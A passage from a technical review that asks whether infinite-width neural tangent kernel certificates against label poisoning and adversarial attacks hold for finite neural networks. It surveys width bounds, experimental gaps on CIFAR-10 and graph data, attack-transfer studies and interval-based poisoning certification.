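or $n^4/\lambda_0^4$ for $\pm1$ labels. Zhu evaluated both conditions for $\tanh$ and $\delta=0.01$ on random inputs of length 1.

| Training points | Input dimension | Estimated $\lambda_0$ | Width for the initial kernel | Width for kernel drift |
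|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.048–0.066 | $1.8$–$2.7\cdot10^8$ | $2.5$–$5.4\cdot10^{15}$ |
| 32 | 16 | 0.054–0.086 | $3.9$–$9.0\cdot10^8$ | $1.0$–$5.5\cdot10^{16}$ |

A sharper estimate of the variance makes the first requirement much easier to meet. Zhu estimates that, at the accuracy the proof needs, it reduces the width required for the initial kernel by a factor of about 50 with 16 training points and about 120 with 32. It does not reduce the width required to control kernel drift, which sets the overall requirement. By extrapolation, going from 32 to 50,000 training points with the same $\lambda_0$ would multiply the drift requirement by $6\cdot10^{12}$, to at least $6\cdot10^{28}$. This figure is optimistic because adding training points can lower the smallest eigenvalue but cannot raise it.

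These widths are sufficient, and much narrower networks may behave the same way, but a practitioner cannot use this theorem to justify a certificate for any network small enough to build. The theorem also covers only the error on the training points, while transferring a certificate requires a bound on the difference between the network's and the kernel's predictions at a test input. Zhu proves a separate bound, of order $1/\sqrt w$, on the gap between the network and its linear approximation at any input, but has not yet combined it with the main theorem.

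The $\ln w/\sqrt w$ formula looks much more favourable if one ignores its constant. Suppose the constant is 1, there are 50,000 training points with binary labels, and all kernel entries are equal. At the largest $C$ that ScaLabelCert permits, the kernel model's output is then the average training label, and each label flip changes it by $2/50{,}000$. Dividing the deviation by that amount gives the number of flips that must be subtracted from the certified number to allow for finite width.

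| Width | $\ln w/\sqrt w$ | Flips given up |
|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.092 | 2,303 |
| $10^6$ | 0.0138 | 345 |
| $10^8$ | 0.0018 | 46 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.00023 | 6 |

A prediction with a certified radius of 400 flips at infinite width would have a radius of about 55 flips at width one million and no certificate at width 10,000. The true constant is unknown and also depends on $C$. Lowering $C$ shrinks both the bound on the deviation and the kernel's output, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of flips lost from the radius.

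The constant can be calculated for a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, like the one that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify on CIFAR-10. The Hessian's norm is then exactly $\|x\|/\sqrt{wd}$, with no logarithm and no dependence on $R$. Suppose that the inputs have $\|x\|^2=d$, the initial output is zero, the penalty is on distance from the initial parameters, and the kernel entries are again all equal, now to 2. The largest permitted $C$ is then $1/(2n)$, so the parameters move a distance of at most 1, and the network deviates from a kernel model with its own initial NTK by at most about $1.9/\sqrt w$. Allowing for this deviation reduces the number of certified flips by 480 at width 10,000 and by 48 at width one million, roughly a fifth and a seventh of the figures in the table. The difference between the initial NTK and its infinite-width limit would add to this reduction.

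## How closely do trained finite networks follow their kernel limit?

The proved bounds are too loose for any network small enough to build, so the finite-width deviation has to be measured experimentally. It arises partly because the empirical NTK drifts during training and partly because the random initial weights affect both the initial kernel and the initial output. Many experiments measure only the drift.

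### Small datasets and small learning rates

Lee and colleagues published the most favourable measurements in 2019. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and compared the empirical NTK before and after. The relative change shrank roughly as $1/w$ as the width $w$ grew, faster than the $1/\sqrt w$ that their theorem guarantees. A network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, closely followed its linear approximation in both individual outputs and average loss. So did a wide residual network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

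All these runs used learning rates small enough to approximate continuous training. The error also grew with dataset size, although widening the network could offset this.

The experiments mostly compared each network with its own linear approximation. When Lee and colleagues also tried the infinite-width NTK, it predicted training less accurately than the empirical NTK. This is because the kernel's drift during training falls roughly as $1/w$, while the difference between the initial kernel and its limit falls only as $1/\sqrt w$. At width 10,000 these are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. For a wide network trained gently on little data, the larger error is therefore the difference between the initial kernel and its limit, which linearisation experiments don't measure.

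Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, compared a five-layer fully connected network with its infinite-width kernel. On clean data, the network's accuracy stayed close to the kernel's throughout training, but accuracy curves do not show whether the two models agreed on individual images.

### Accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran a much larger comparison on CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images. Their fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048. Their convolutional networks had eight layers with 512 channels each, and some of these averaged over image positions before the output layer (pooling). The basic set-up used the squared loss, a small learning rate and no weight penalty. The table gives test accuracy in per cent under the NTK parametrisation. "Linearised" networks are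 linear approximations that the researchers trained directly.

| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | One linearised network | Average of 64 linearised networks | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.1 | 48.6 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 71.3 | 55.8 | 65.5 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6 | 85.2 | about 70 | – | 77.0 |

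The single fully connected network is 12.1 percentage points less accurate than its kernel limit, so on at least 12.1% of the test images the kernel must be right and the network wrong. A kernel certificate for any of these images would be false for the network even without an attack. Certified images may have larger margins than average and so produce fewer of these disagreements, but the experiment did not measure this.

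Averaging the outputs of 64 fully connected networks almost closes the gap, so most of the gap comes from random variation between initialisations. Subtracting the initial output from a single network raises its accuracy to 51.7%, recovering a little under half of the difference. A linearised network treated the same way reaches 52.1%. Its kernel does not drift during training, so the remaining 6 points come mostly from the random initial kernel. For this architecture, a kernel certificate describes an average over many networks better than any single network.

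Convolutional networks behave differently. Without pooling, the 64 networks score about 6 points higher than the 64 linearised ones, which differ only in that their kernel cannot drift. With pooling, even a single network beats the kernel, and averaging widens the gap to 8 points. Arora and colleagues also found that kernels with pooling fall behind the finite networks, although the difference in their six-layer comparison without pooling was only 2 points.

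The linearised network with pooling did badly for a different reason. Its kernel matrix has eigenvalues of very different sizes, which makes training slow. After more than 10 million steps, it still fitted less than 90% of the training data. The good match for the wide residual network in 2019 therefore does not imply that such networks and their linear approximations agree after unlimited training.

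Ordinary training methods widen these gaps. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping together raised the network without pooling to 75.9%, 9 points above its kernel.

In the same study, Lee and colleagues ran a small robustness test without an attacker, measuring how much accuracy fell when they shifted and cropped test images. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with weight decay lost it much more slowly. In the infinite-width limit, this architecture gains nothing from applying the same filter at every position. A kernel certificate could therefore miss robustness to shifts that a narrower network has acquired through training.

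### How far the kernel moves

Fully connected networks can be close to the kernel regime and still deviate substantially from the kernel limit because of their random initialisation. For other networks, the kernel's drift during training matters more. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tracked the empirical NTK through training. According to the summary of its result in *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025), the kernel evolves early in training and changes little afterwards.

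A kernel that stops changing early in training is still a problem for poisoning certificates, because its final values depend on the training data. LabelCert and ScaLabelCert hold the kernel fixed while the labels change. In the earlier example with four training points, flipping the first label left a margin of 0.1. If training on the flipped label also raised that point's kernel value by 50%, its contribution would be $-0.6$ instead of $-0.4$. The output would then be $-0.1$, and the certificate would be wrong.

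Nikolaou and colleagues measured how drift depends on width under more ordinary training. They trained fully connected networks with three or four layers on small amounts of image data, using the cross-entropy loss and Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. They summarised the kernel by its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix, and computed

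$$\beta=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\hat\Theta_{\text{trained}}-\operatorname{Tr}\hat\Theta_0}{\operatorname{Tr}\hat\Theta_0},$$

where "trained" means the point of lowest test loss. For wide networks, $\beta$ fell as $w^{-0.8}$ with three layers and $w^{-0.7}$ with four. This supports the 2019 finding that drift falls faster than $1/\sqrt w$, although here it falls more slowly than $1/w$.

The decline in $\beta$ began at a width of about 500 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this as the largest width that supports feature learning, and note that the layers of large language models are more than ten times wider. That interpretation is too strong for judging certificates, because drift only starts to shrink at this width, and at the measured rates a tenfold reduction takes 18 to 27 times the width.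 The networks were also shallow and were trained on little data, which favours the kernel regime.

The trace is also a crude measure. If every kernel entry doubles, the trace doubles, but kernel regression without a penalty gives the same predictions. And the trace can stay the same while the similarities between particular inputs change enough to alter the predicted class.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether practical architectures meet conditions that hold in the kernel regime. One condition limits how much the network's gradients may change within a certain distance of the initial parameters. A two-layer ReLU network failed it at widths up to 10 million, even with only 16 training points. In theory, the change in this case falls with width $w$ as $w^{-1/6}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times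 the width. A ten-layer wide residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the condition by many orders of magnitude, and more data widened the gap.

This test is stricter than a certificate needs. Wenger and colleagues checked random parameter settings rather than those that training visits, and the condition is meant to guarantee fast optimisation, so failing it does not prove that the outputs deviate from the kernel limit. Their experiment on learning several tasks in sequence is more informative. In a two-layer network, the relative distance that the parameters moved approached zero as the width grew. In wide residual networks trained to high accuracy, the distance stayed large even at widths beyond those used in practice. When these residual networks were trained only briefly, wider ones forgot less, mainly because they had learned less to begin with, although the result looked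 like kernel behaviour.

### What pushes a network out of the kernel regime

Large learning rates are the clearest cause of departures from the kernel limit. With the squared loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the linear model's training error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. If $\lambda=10$ and $\eta=0.3$, the factor is $-2$, so the error doubles in size at every step and the linear model diverges. A real network can still converge because the growing error moves its parameters a long way, to a region where the largest eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$ (about 6.7 here), but its kernel is then different. Greater width does not prevent this if the learning rate stays too large for the linear model to converge.

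Large learning rates are normal practice and often improve accuracy. In the 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues, large learning rates raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points for fully connected networks and convolutional networks with pooling, and by 5 points for convolutional networks without pooling in the standard parametrisation.

Long training has an effect that depends on the loss. With the squared loss and a small learning rate, the training error of a sufficiently wide network decays exponentially, so the total movement is finite and extra training adds almost nothing. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, has no such stopping point. For two classes it is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and it keeps falling as the output $f$ grows in the direction of the label $y$. For one training point with label $+1$ and a kernel value of 1, the output follows

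$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{f}} ,$$

so that it is about 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time one million. The parameters must keep moving to produce these outputs, and no fixed distance from initialisation contains them. In the 2019 experiments by Lee and colleagues, the error of the linear approximation became much worse late in cross-entropy training if the two models had already separated before this steady growth began. Nikolaou and colleagues found that, for networks of different widths, the trace rose by the same amount with each tenfold reduction in training loss. Because a small cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-yf}$, this means that the kernel grew in step with the margin. The hinge loss in the certificates avoids the problem, since it stops pushing once a training point reaches a margin of 1.

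Depth matters because the effects of successive layers multiply. In a network without activation functions, each random layer of width $w$ multiplies the squared length of its input by a factor with mean 1 and variance $2/w$. After $L$ layers the variance of the product is

$$\left(1+\frac2w\right)^{L}-1 .$$

At width 1,000, the standard deviation is 10% with 5 layers and 47% with 100. The empirical NTK contains such products, so its initial value becomes more random with depth. Small changes to many layers during training also compound. Wenger and colleagues cite proofs in which the required width grows as the sixth power of the depth, or exponentially with it. They also observed that networks with three and five layers were less linear than a shallow one. Many practical networks are deep enough for these effects to matter.

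The learning-rate threshold also depends on the parametrisation. Standard software draws the output weights with variance $1/w$ instead of multiplying them by $1/\sqrt w$ afterwards. The initial function is the same, but the gradient with respect to each output weight is $\sqrt w$ times larger, so the output layer's part of the kernel grows in proportion to $w$. A learning rate below the threshold at width 1,000 can be far above it at width 10,000.

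Under the standard parametrisation, lowering the learning rate as $1/w$ restores the kernel regime, but with a different kernel. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden layer's contribution to the kernel vanishes relative to the output layer's, which leaves the Gaussian-process kernel. A certificate based on the NTK would therefore be for the wrong model at any width. Lee and colleagues note that the standard and NTK parametrisations train identically if each layer has its own learning rate, but the default is the standard parametrisation with a single rate.

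Weight decay is also common, and it breaks the match because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their initial values.

### The limit that keeps feature learning

The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, keeps feature learning in the infinite-width limit by setting the initialisation, multipliers and learning rate of each layer so that its representation changes by a fixed amount however wide the network is. With one hidden layer, the output is

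$$f(x)=\frac1w\sum_{j=1}^{w}v_j\,\phi(\langle u_j,x\rangle),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, and the learning rate is proportional to $w$. The gradient for a hidden unit's weights $u_j$ is of order $1/w$, so each step moves them by an amount that does not depend on width. In the NTK parametrisation the multiplier is $1/\sqrt w$ and the learning rate is constant, so each step moves them by order $1/\sqrt w$. The output changes by a similar amount in both cases.

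µP has an advantage for comparing widths, since the random initial output shrinks as $1/\sqrt w$ and disappears in the limit. Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σ Transfer*, prove a further kind of stability for fully connected ReLU networks trained under µP for a fixed number of steps. On any finite set of inputs, both the outputs and a suitably rescaled kernel, computed at the trained weights, converge as the width grows. In an experiment on MNIST, they chose a parameter that controls predictive uncertainty at width 128 and reused it at width 4,096, which raised the test loss by only 0.002.

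This is evidence that µP networks of different widths behave alike, but transfer requires stronger evidence. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, covers only a finite set of inputs after training on one dataset, and does not consider an attacker. The experiment compares only average losses. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a theory that also models the random fluctuations of finite networks around a feature-learning limit, and that has been applied to toy problems and CIFAR-10. A certificate would need a worst-case bound on these fluctuations rather than a description of their typical size.

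The certificates described so far are all for the NTK or Gaussian-process limits, and it is unclear whether anyone has computed one for the µP limit. Certifying against poisoning would be particularly difficult there because the converged kernel depends on the training data. Each poisoned dataset has its own kernel, which the certifier cannot find without following the training run.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that for networks with one hidden layer, µP coincides with the mean-field limit, which describes the network by a distribution over its hidden units. Under specific conditions, training reaches the best such distribution. Finding that distribution is a convex problem when the loss is convex, so optimality conditions could in principle replace the training run, as they do for the SVM. However, the unknown would be an entire distribution rather than one coefficient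 per training point.

### Frozen features and end-to-end training

The evidence for kernel certificates is strongest when a practitioner trains only a small model on top of frozen features. If training changes only the last layer, the network is linear in its trained parameters, so its kernel is the inner product of the frozen features and stays fixed during training at any width. The CIFAR-10 model that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify has this same kernel, up to constants. Their certificate is therefore also exact for an ordinary linear SVM on the same features, with a matching penalty and bias, and needs no infinite-width argument.

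A head with a nonlinear hidden layer deviates from its limit, but the practitioner can avoid most causes of drift by using one hidden layer, a small learning rate and the squared or hinge loss. With 512 input features, a million hidden units need about 513 million parameters, which is feasible. These choices are not enough at moderate width, since the fully connected networks in the 2020 comparison lost many points from initial randomness alone. Pairing hidden units and adding width would reduce this error, and good features should also help by producing larger margins.

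Gosch and colleagues and Sabanayagam and colleagues certify graph networks that lie between the two cases. On Cora-MLb, the frozen input features and the small number of labels favour the kernel regime, but the whole graph network is trained.

Deep image classifiers trained end to end are usually trained with cross-entropy, a large learning rate, weight decay and many layers. A practitioner could avoid these to stay near the kernel limit without necessarily losing much accuracy. In the 2020 study, the kernel with pooling reached 83.2% with better image preprocessing, compared with 83.8% to 84.9% for finite networks. A network and kernel with similar accuracy could still disagree on individual images.

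## What do attack and robust-training experiments show about transfer?

The most direct way to test a poisoning certificate is to train finite networks on poisoned datasets that the certificate covers and count how many certified predictions change. A single change would prove that the certificate does not transfer to that network.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test. Gosch and colleagues and Sabanayagam and colleagues both state that all their experimental results concern the infinite-width limit. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do train finite models, but they certify them with another method, which bounds how far poisoned labels can push the parameters during training. In one experiment, they compare this method with ScaLabelCert on the same SimCLR features of CIFAR-10 images. ScaLabelCert achieves much higher certified accuracy for the infinitely wide network than the other method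 does for a trained linear layer. Because the two certificates are for different models, the comparison doesn't test whether either certificate holds for the other model. A single linear layer also has no hidden units, so it cannot show how width affects transfer.

### What a direct test would involve

In the smallest LabelCert experiments, it is feasible to test a finite network directly. Cora-MLb has 20 binary training labels, and no prediction is still certified at four flips, so the test only needs to cover up to three. There are 1,351 ways to flip at most three labels, including flipping none. Training a finite graph network on each resulting dataset, always from the same initial weights, would give its exact worst case. Each run produces predictions for all 1,215 unlabelled nodes, so if a run takes ten seconds, the whole test takes less than four hours. LabelCert would need about ten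 hours for the same nodes at a single attack budget, assuming 30 seconds per node.

The networks would have to be trained with a penalty on the distance from their initial weights, so that their infinite-width limit is the NTK support vector machine.

Gosch and colleagues describe their certificate as probabilistic when applied to a finite network, but they don't give a numerical failure probability. Repeating the test with different initial weights would provide an estimate. If a certified prediction stays the same under every relabelling for 100 independent initialisations, its failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

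Sabanayagam and colleagues argue that their guarantees apply to the population of networks rather than to one fixed set of weights, because the NTK is an expectation over initialisations. But a guarantee of this kind doesn't imply that most individual networks satisfy the certificate. Suppose the kernel's output after the worst attack is 0.1, and finite networks' outputs are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The certificate then holds for the kernel and the average output, but fails for about 31% of the networks.

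The same training runs would also test the collective certificates. On synthetic graphs with three of 20 labels flipped, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that 48.0% of a GCN's predictions stayed the same under the worst attack. For the SGC, the figure was 34.3 percentage points higher, with a standard deviation of 8.3. If the kernel's ranking of architectures holds for finite networks, a gap this large should be visible in them. The ranking could hold even if some individual certificates do not. Smaller gaps would be of little use for this test, such as the 2.6-point lead that another architecture, GIN, had over the GCN on the same graphs, with a standard deviation of 9.0.

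The certificates also predict how robustness depends on the graph. Gosch and colleagues found that denser connections raised certified accuracy against small feature changes but lowered it against large ones. Their certificate is incomplete, so part of this pattern could come from the bounds. But Sabanayagam and colleagues found a similar reversal with exact certificates for label flipping, which suggests that the reversal is a real property of the kernel models. Ordinary attacks could help to show whether finite graph networks behave the same way.

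Testing every relabelling is impossible for larger datasets, such as one with 50,000 labels and 1,000 flips. The practical option is to train the network on the relabelling that leaves the kernel with the smallest margin, which ScaLabelCert's sorting procedure identifies. If a certified prediction changes, the certificate is false for that network. The certificate could still be false when the prediction stays the same, because the finite network may be most sensitive to different labels.

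The earlier example with four training points shows how this can happen. The points contributed 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to the kernel's output, so flipping the first label was the worst case. Suppose that in a finite network the contributions are 0.35, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. Flipping the first label leaves an output of 0.25, so the class stays the same. Flipping the second leaves $-0.05$ and changes the class. The certificate for one flip is therefore false for this network, but a test that tried only the kernel's worst case would not detect the error.

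### Attacks computed from the kernel

Researchers have more often tested whether attacks transfer. They find inputs or training data that cause errors in the kernel model, then check whether the same data cause errors in a finite network. The kernel's explicit formula lets them find these attacks without training a network.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Tsilivis and Kempe computed test-time adversarial examples from the NTK. These examples also fooled the corresponding finite networks when those networks trained in the kernel regime. Tsilivis and Kempe also split the kernel model's prediction into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. The components with the largest eigenvalues, which training fits first, tended to be robust. Some of the others improved accuracy on clean data but were easy to attack.

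Yuan and Wu used the kernel to poison training data, finding small changes to the images that would make a network generalise badly. The poisoned data also harmed finite networks, whose test accuracy fell from 99% to 15% on MNIST, from 92% to 33% on CIFAR-10 and from 99% to 72% on a two-class subset of ImageNet. These drops show that the kernel captures something important about how finite networks respond to poisoned data.

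However, attack transfer cannot confirm a certificate, because the two concern different test points. At a certified point, no permitted attack changes the kernel's prediction, so there is no successful attack to transfer. Suppose the kernel is vulnerable on 70 of 100 test images and certified on the other 30. If attacks on the kernel fool a finite network on 65 of the 70, the transfer rate is 93%, but that rate does not cover the 30 certified images. If an attack designed for the finite network succeeds on five of those, one in six certificates fails for that network.

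High transfer rates are also weak evidence that two models compute nearly the same function. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks with different architectures, and such networks can share a weakness while disagreeing on many inputs. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the components they studied were surprisingly consistent across architectures.

Attack transfer can support only the certifier's negative results. When an exact certificate fails, some permitted attack changes the kernel's prediction. If the same attack usually works on finite networks, the kernel does not badly underestimate their robustness, though underestimating it would be safer than overestimating it.

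An attack on the finite network itself would be more informative. Any success at a certified point would show that the certificate does not transfer to that network. The success rate on certified points could also be measured at several widths, and it should fall towards zero if the certificates become true as the width grows. Failed attacks would still not prove that the certificates hold.

### Attacks on labels and the collective certificate

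*Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, by Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, comes closest to the setting of LabelCert. One of their attacks replaces the graph network with a kernel model based on its NTK and trains that model on a regression loss. They also ran the experiment in which one label flip cut a GCN's accuracy by more than 17%. Sabanayagam and colleagues report that this experiment used a small version of Cora-ML.

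This drop does not refute the collective certificate for a GCN on Cora-MLb, under which one flip can change at most 13.6% of predictions on average. If the drop is measured in percentage points, more than 17% of the predictions must have changed from right to wrong, which is more than the certificate allows. But the graphs, class structure and training differ, and the certified share had a standard deviation of 6.1 points between random draws. A proper test would be simple, because on the same graph with the same training labels, a single flip that changes more predictions than the certificate permits would refute transfer.

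Sabanayagam and colleagues say that earlier work with attacks had not observed the plateaus in the collective certificates. Finite networks may not have these plateaus, or the attacks may have been too weak to reveal them. If an attack finds the worst relabelling at six flips but not at four, it overestimates robustness at four, and a curve that is flat between the two appears to fall. Attack curves for finite networks therefore cannot show that the plateaus are an artefact of infinite width unless the attacks are close to optimal.

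### Adversarial training changes the kernel

The experiments above mostly concern networks trained in the ordinary way, but people who need robustness to test-time attacks usually use adversarial training. A kernel certificate is useful for adversarially trained networks only if a kernel can also describe their training.

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues tracked the empirical NTK and found that adversarial training quickly moves it to a different kernel from the one that standard training reaches. The new kernel is itself a source of robustness, because when they froze it and continued with standard training, which uses no attacked examples, the classifier was still robust. When they continued with adversarial training on a fixed kernel, the classifier reached 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with changes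 of up to 4/255 per pixel.

In Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments, the kernel stabilized much earlier under adversarial training than under standard training. Both studies therefore found an early phase in which the kernel changes, followed by a phase in which training looks lazy.

The kernel that stays fixed in the late phase is not the infinite-width NTK that the certificate uses, so its stability does not show that the certificate holds for the finite network. If the robustness comes from the kernel that the network learned early in training, the certificate does not account for it and may fail to certify inputs on which the finite network is robust. The change in the kernel can also lead to false guarantees, because a kernel that is more robust on average may be less robust for a particular input.

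The learned kernel would describe the late phase better, but only for test-time attacks, because poisoned training data would change the learned kernel too.

### Can a fixed kernel be trained robustly?

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023), Fu and Wang proved that adversarial training also has a kernel limit, in which a sufficiently wide network stays close to its linear approximation. For the squared loss, they derived an explicit formula for the whole course of training. According to this formula, a wide network trained adversarially for long enough approaches the one that standard training would have produced. Fu and Wang offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting, the common observation that long adversarial training can make a network less robust.

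A simple calculation shows how the effect of the attacks can fade. With the squared loss, the gradient that guides an attack on a training input is

$$\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\big(f(x)-y\big)^2=\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla_x f(x).$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is proportional to the remaining error. When the error falls from 0.5 to 0.005 and the slope of $f$ stays the same, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 100. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient then hardly moves the input, so the network trains on almost clean data. Many practical attacks take steps of fixed size instead, so how far the prediction applies to ordinary adversarial training depends partly on the attack.

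Fu and Wang also built Adv-NTK, a training algorithm for infinitely wide networks, and found that it made them about as robust as comparable finite networks. This is compatible with the results of Loo and colleagues, in which much of the robustness came from a change in the kernel. A fixed kernel can support some robustness if training stops at the right point or is suitably regularised, though a learned kernel can support more. Wang and colleagues observed adversarial training fail close to the initial weights in particular two-layer networks, which doesn't imply that every fixed kernel must fail.

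Like comparisons of clean accuracy, Fu and Wang's comparison of robust accuracy is limited as evidence of transfer, because the infinite and finite networks may resist attacks on different images. In the extreme case, the two robust accuracies would match even though every certificate for the infinite network was false for the finite one.

### Penalising the slope

Another way to train for robustness is to penalise the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. When the Jacobian is small, small changes to the input have little effect on the outputs. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (Kim and Yang, 2023) proves that the outputs and Jacobian of a fully connected network at initialisation jointly converge to a Gaussian process as its width grows. In the infinite-width limit, training follows a linear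 differential equation that uses a variant of the NTK.

The linear approximation makes the reason clear. For a network with a single output, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 .$$

If $f$ is linear in its parameters, so are its slopes. Training is then kernel regression with additional targets: the output at $x_i$ should be $y_i$, and each slope at $x_i$ should be zero. The larger kernel matrix contains the NTK along with its derivatives

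$$\frac{\partial\Theta(x_i,x_j)}{\partial x_j}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\partial^2\Theta(x_i,x_j)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

With $n$ training points and $d$ features there are $n(d+1)$ targets, or 78,500 for just 100 images with 784 pixels each. The activation function also has to be smooth. For ReLU, the second derivatives of the kernel become infinite when its two inputs are equal.

This description would make new certificates possible. The slope targets are always zero, so the output remains linear in the training labels, and the sorting procedure for label flips would still work, though it would have to use the much larger matrix. A test-time certificate would still need bounds on the kernel away from the training inputs, because a function can be flat at every training point and steep between them.

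Kim and Yang tested their theory on wide finite networks and found it relevant. Agreement between a finite network's slopes and the kernel's is useful for test-time certificates because a small difference between their outputs on clean inputs can grow under attack. If the outputs differ by 0.02 at a clean input and the slopes differ by 0.5, an attack that moves the input by 0.1 may increase the output difference to 0.07. A kernel margin of 0.05 would cover the difference at the clean input but not at the attacked one.

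An attacker acts on the trained network and chooses the direction in which the two models differ most, so convergence of the slopes at initialisation is not enough to show that certificates transfer. Still, these experiments give evidence about a quantity that comparisons of clean accuracy do not measure. Together with the work of Fu and Wang, they show that robust training does not by itself rule out a kernel description. That description fails when training changes the kernel, as it did in the experiments by Loo and colleagues.

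### Does greater width make networks more robust?

The evidence doesn't support a simple rule for how robustness changes with width, so width alone doesn't tell us in which direction a kernel certificate is likely to err.

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Boxi Wu and colleagues separated adversarially trained networks' accuracy on clean inputs from their stability, meaning how often an attack leaves the prediction unchanged. With the same strength of robust regularisation, wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and their overall robustness could be worse. Wu and colleagues concluded that wider networks need stronger regularisation, and that a strength chosen on a small network is a poor guide for a large one.

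A robustness certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If stability kept falling with width up to the infinite-width limit, finite networks would on average be more stable than the limit, and the certificates would tend to be conservative. But the networks in these experiments may be far from the kernel regime, so their trend may not continue to the NTK limit. The trend is also only an average, so there can be exceptions, and the guarantee is false for any exception at a certified point.

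Zhenyu Zhu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their 2022 paper *Robustness in Deep Learning: The Good (Width), the Bad (Depth), and the Ugly (Initialization)*. They proved that width harms robustness when the network has few parameters relative to the data but improves it when the network has many. In lazy training, depth improves robustness under the common LeCun initialisation and reduces it under two others, including the NTK initialisation.

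Zhu and colleagues study average robustness, while the other paper uses adversarial training, which targets the worst perturbation. For very small perturbations, this difference changes the size of the effect more than its trend. In $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation of length $r$ typically changes the output by about $r\|\nabla f\|/\sqrt d$, whereas the worst one changes it by $r\|\nabla f\|$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the worst-case change is about 55 times larger, but both changes are proportional to $\|\nabla f\|$. The training method and the strength of regularisation are therefore more likely sources of the conflict. Larger perturbations could also matter, because the gradient can change over the length of the perturbation.

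Neither trend shows how close a finite network is to its own kernel limit. A network can become less robust as it approaches the limit while its certificates become more reliable. To test transfer, an experiment would have to vary only the width, hold the parametrisation, loss and training time fixed, and attack each network at the points where the kernel is certified.

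## What can be certified on a finite network directly?

The kernel certificates replace a training run with the solution of a convex problem, but they describe an infinitely wide network. Other methods analyze a finite model and its actual training process, so they don't need to bound how far a finite network deviates from an infinitely wide one. However, their guarantees are often weak, and some work only for very small models or for ensembles.

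### Enclosing every reachable parameter

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Abstract Gradient Training. The method follows a training run step by step and keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted poisoning.

At the start each interval contains only the initial value. At each step, the certifier bounds the average gradient over all permitted changes to the current batch and all parameter values in the current intervals. If a parameter's entry in the gradient lies between $G^L$ and $G^U$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, its interval changes to

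$$\theta^L \leftarrow \theta^L-\eta\,G^U,\qquad \theta^U\leftarrow\theta^U-\eta\,G^L .$$

After the last step, the certifier bounds the network's outputs at a test input over all the remaining parameter values. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted poisoning changes the prediction.

This proof holds at any width, but only for a single random seed. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the clean and poisoned runs share the same initial parameters, data order and training settings, so retraining with a new seed requires a new certificate.

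The weakness of the method is that the intervals can only widen. Each step adds $\eta\,(G^U-G^L)$ to the width of an interval, even where real training would bring different runs closer together. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which is also its output, and trains on the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. The attacker can place the target $y$ anywhere in a range of length $\delta$. A real training step gives

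$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta+\eta\,y ,$$

which shrinks any earlier difference between two runs. After $T$ steps the reachable values span $\delta\,(1-(1-\eta)^T)$, which is never more than $\delta$. The interval method instead combines the lowest value of $\theta$ with the gradient at the highest value, although no single run has both. Its interval has width $\delta\,((1+\eta)^T-1)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and 50 steps, the true range is $0.995\,\delta$ and the interval is $116\,\delta$ wide.

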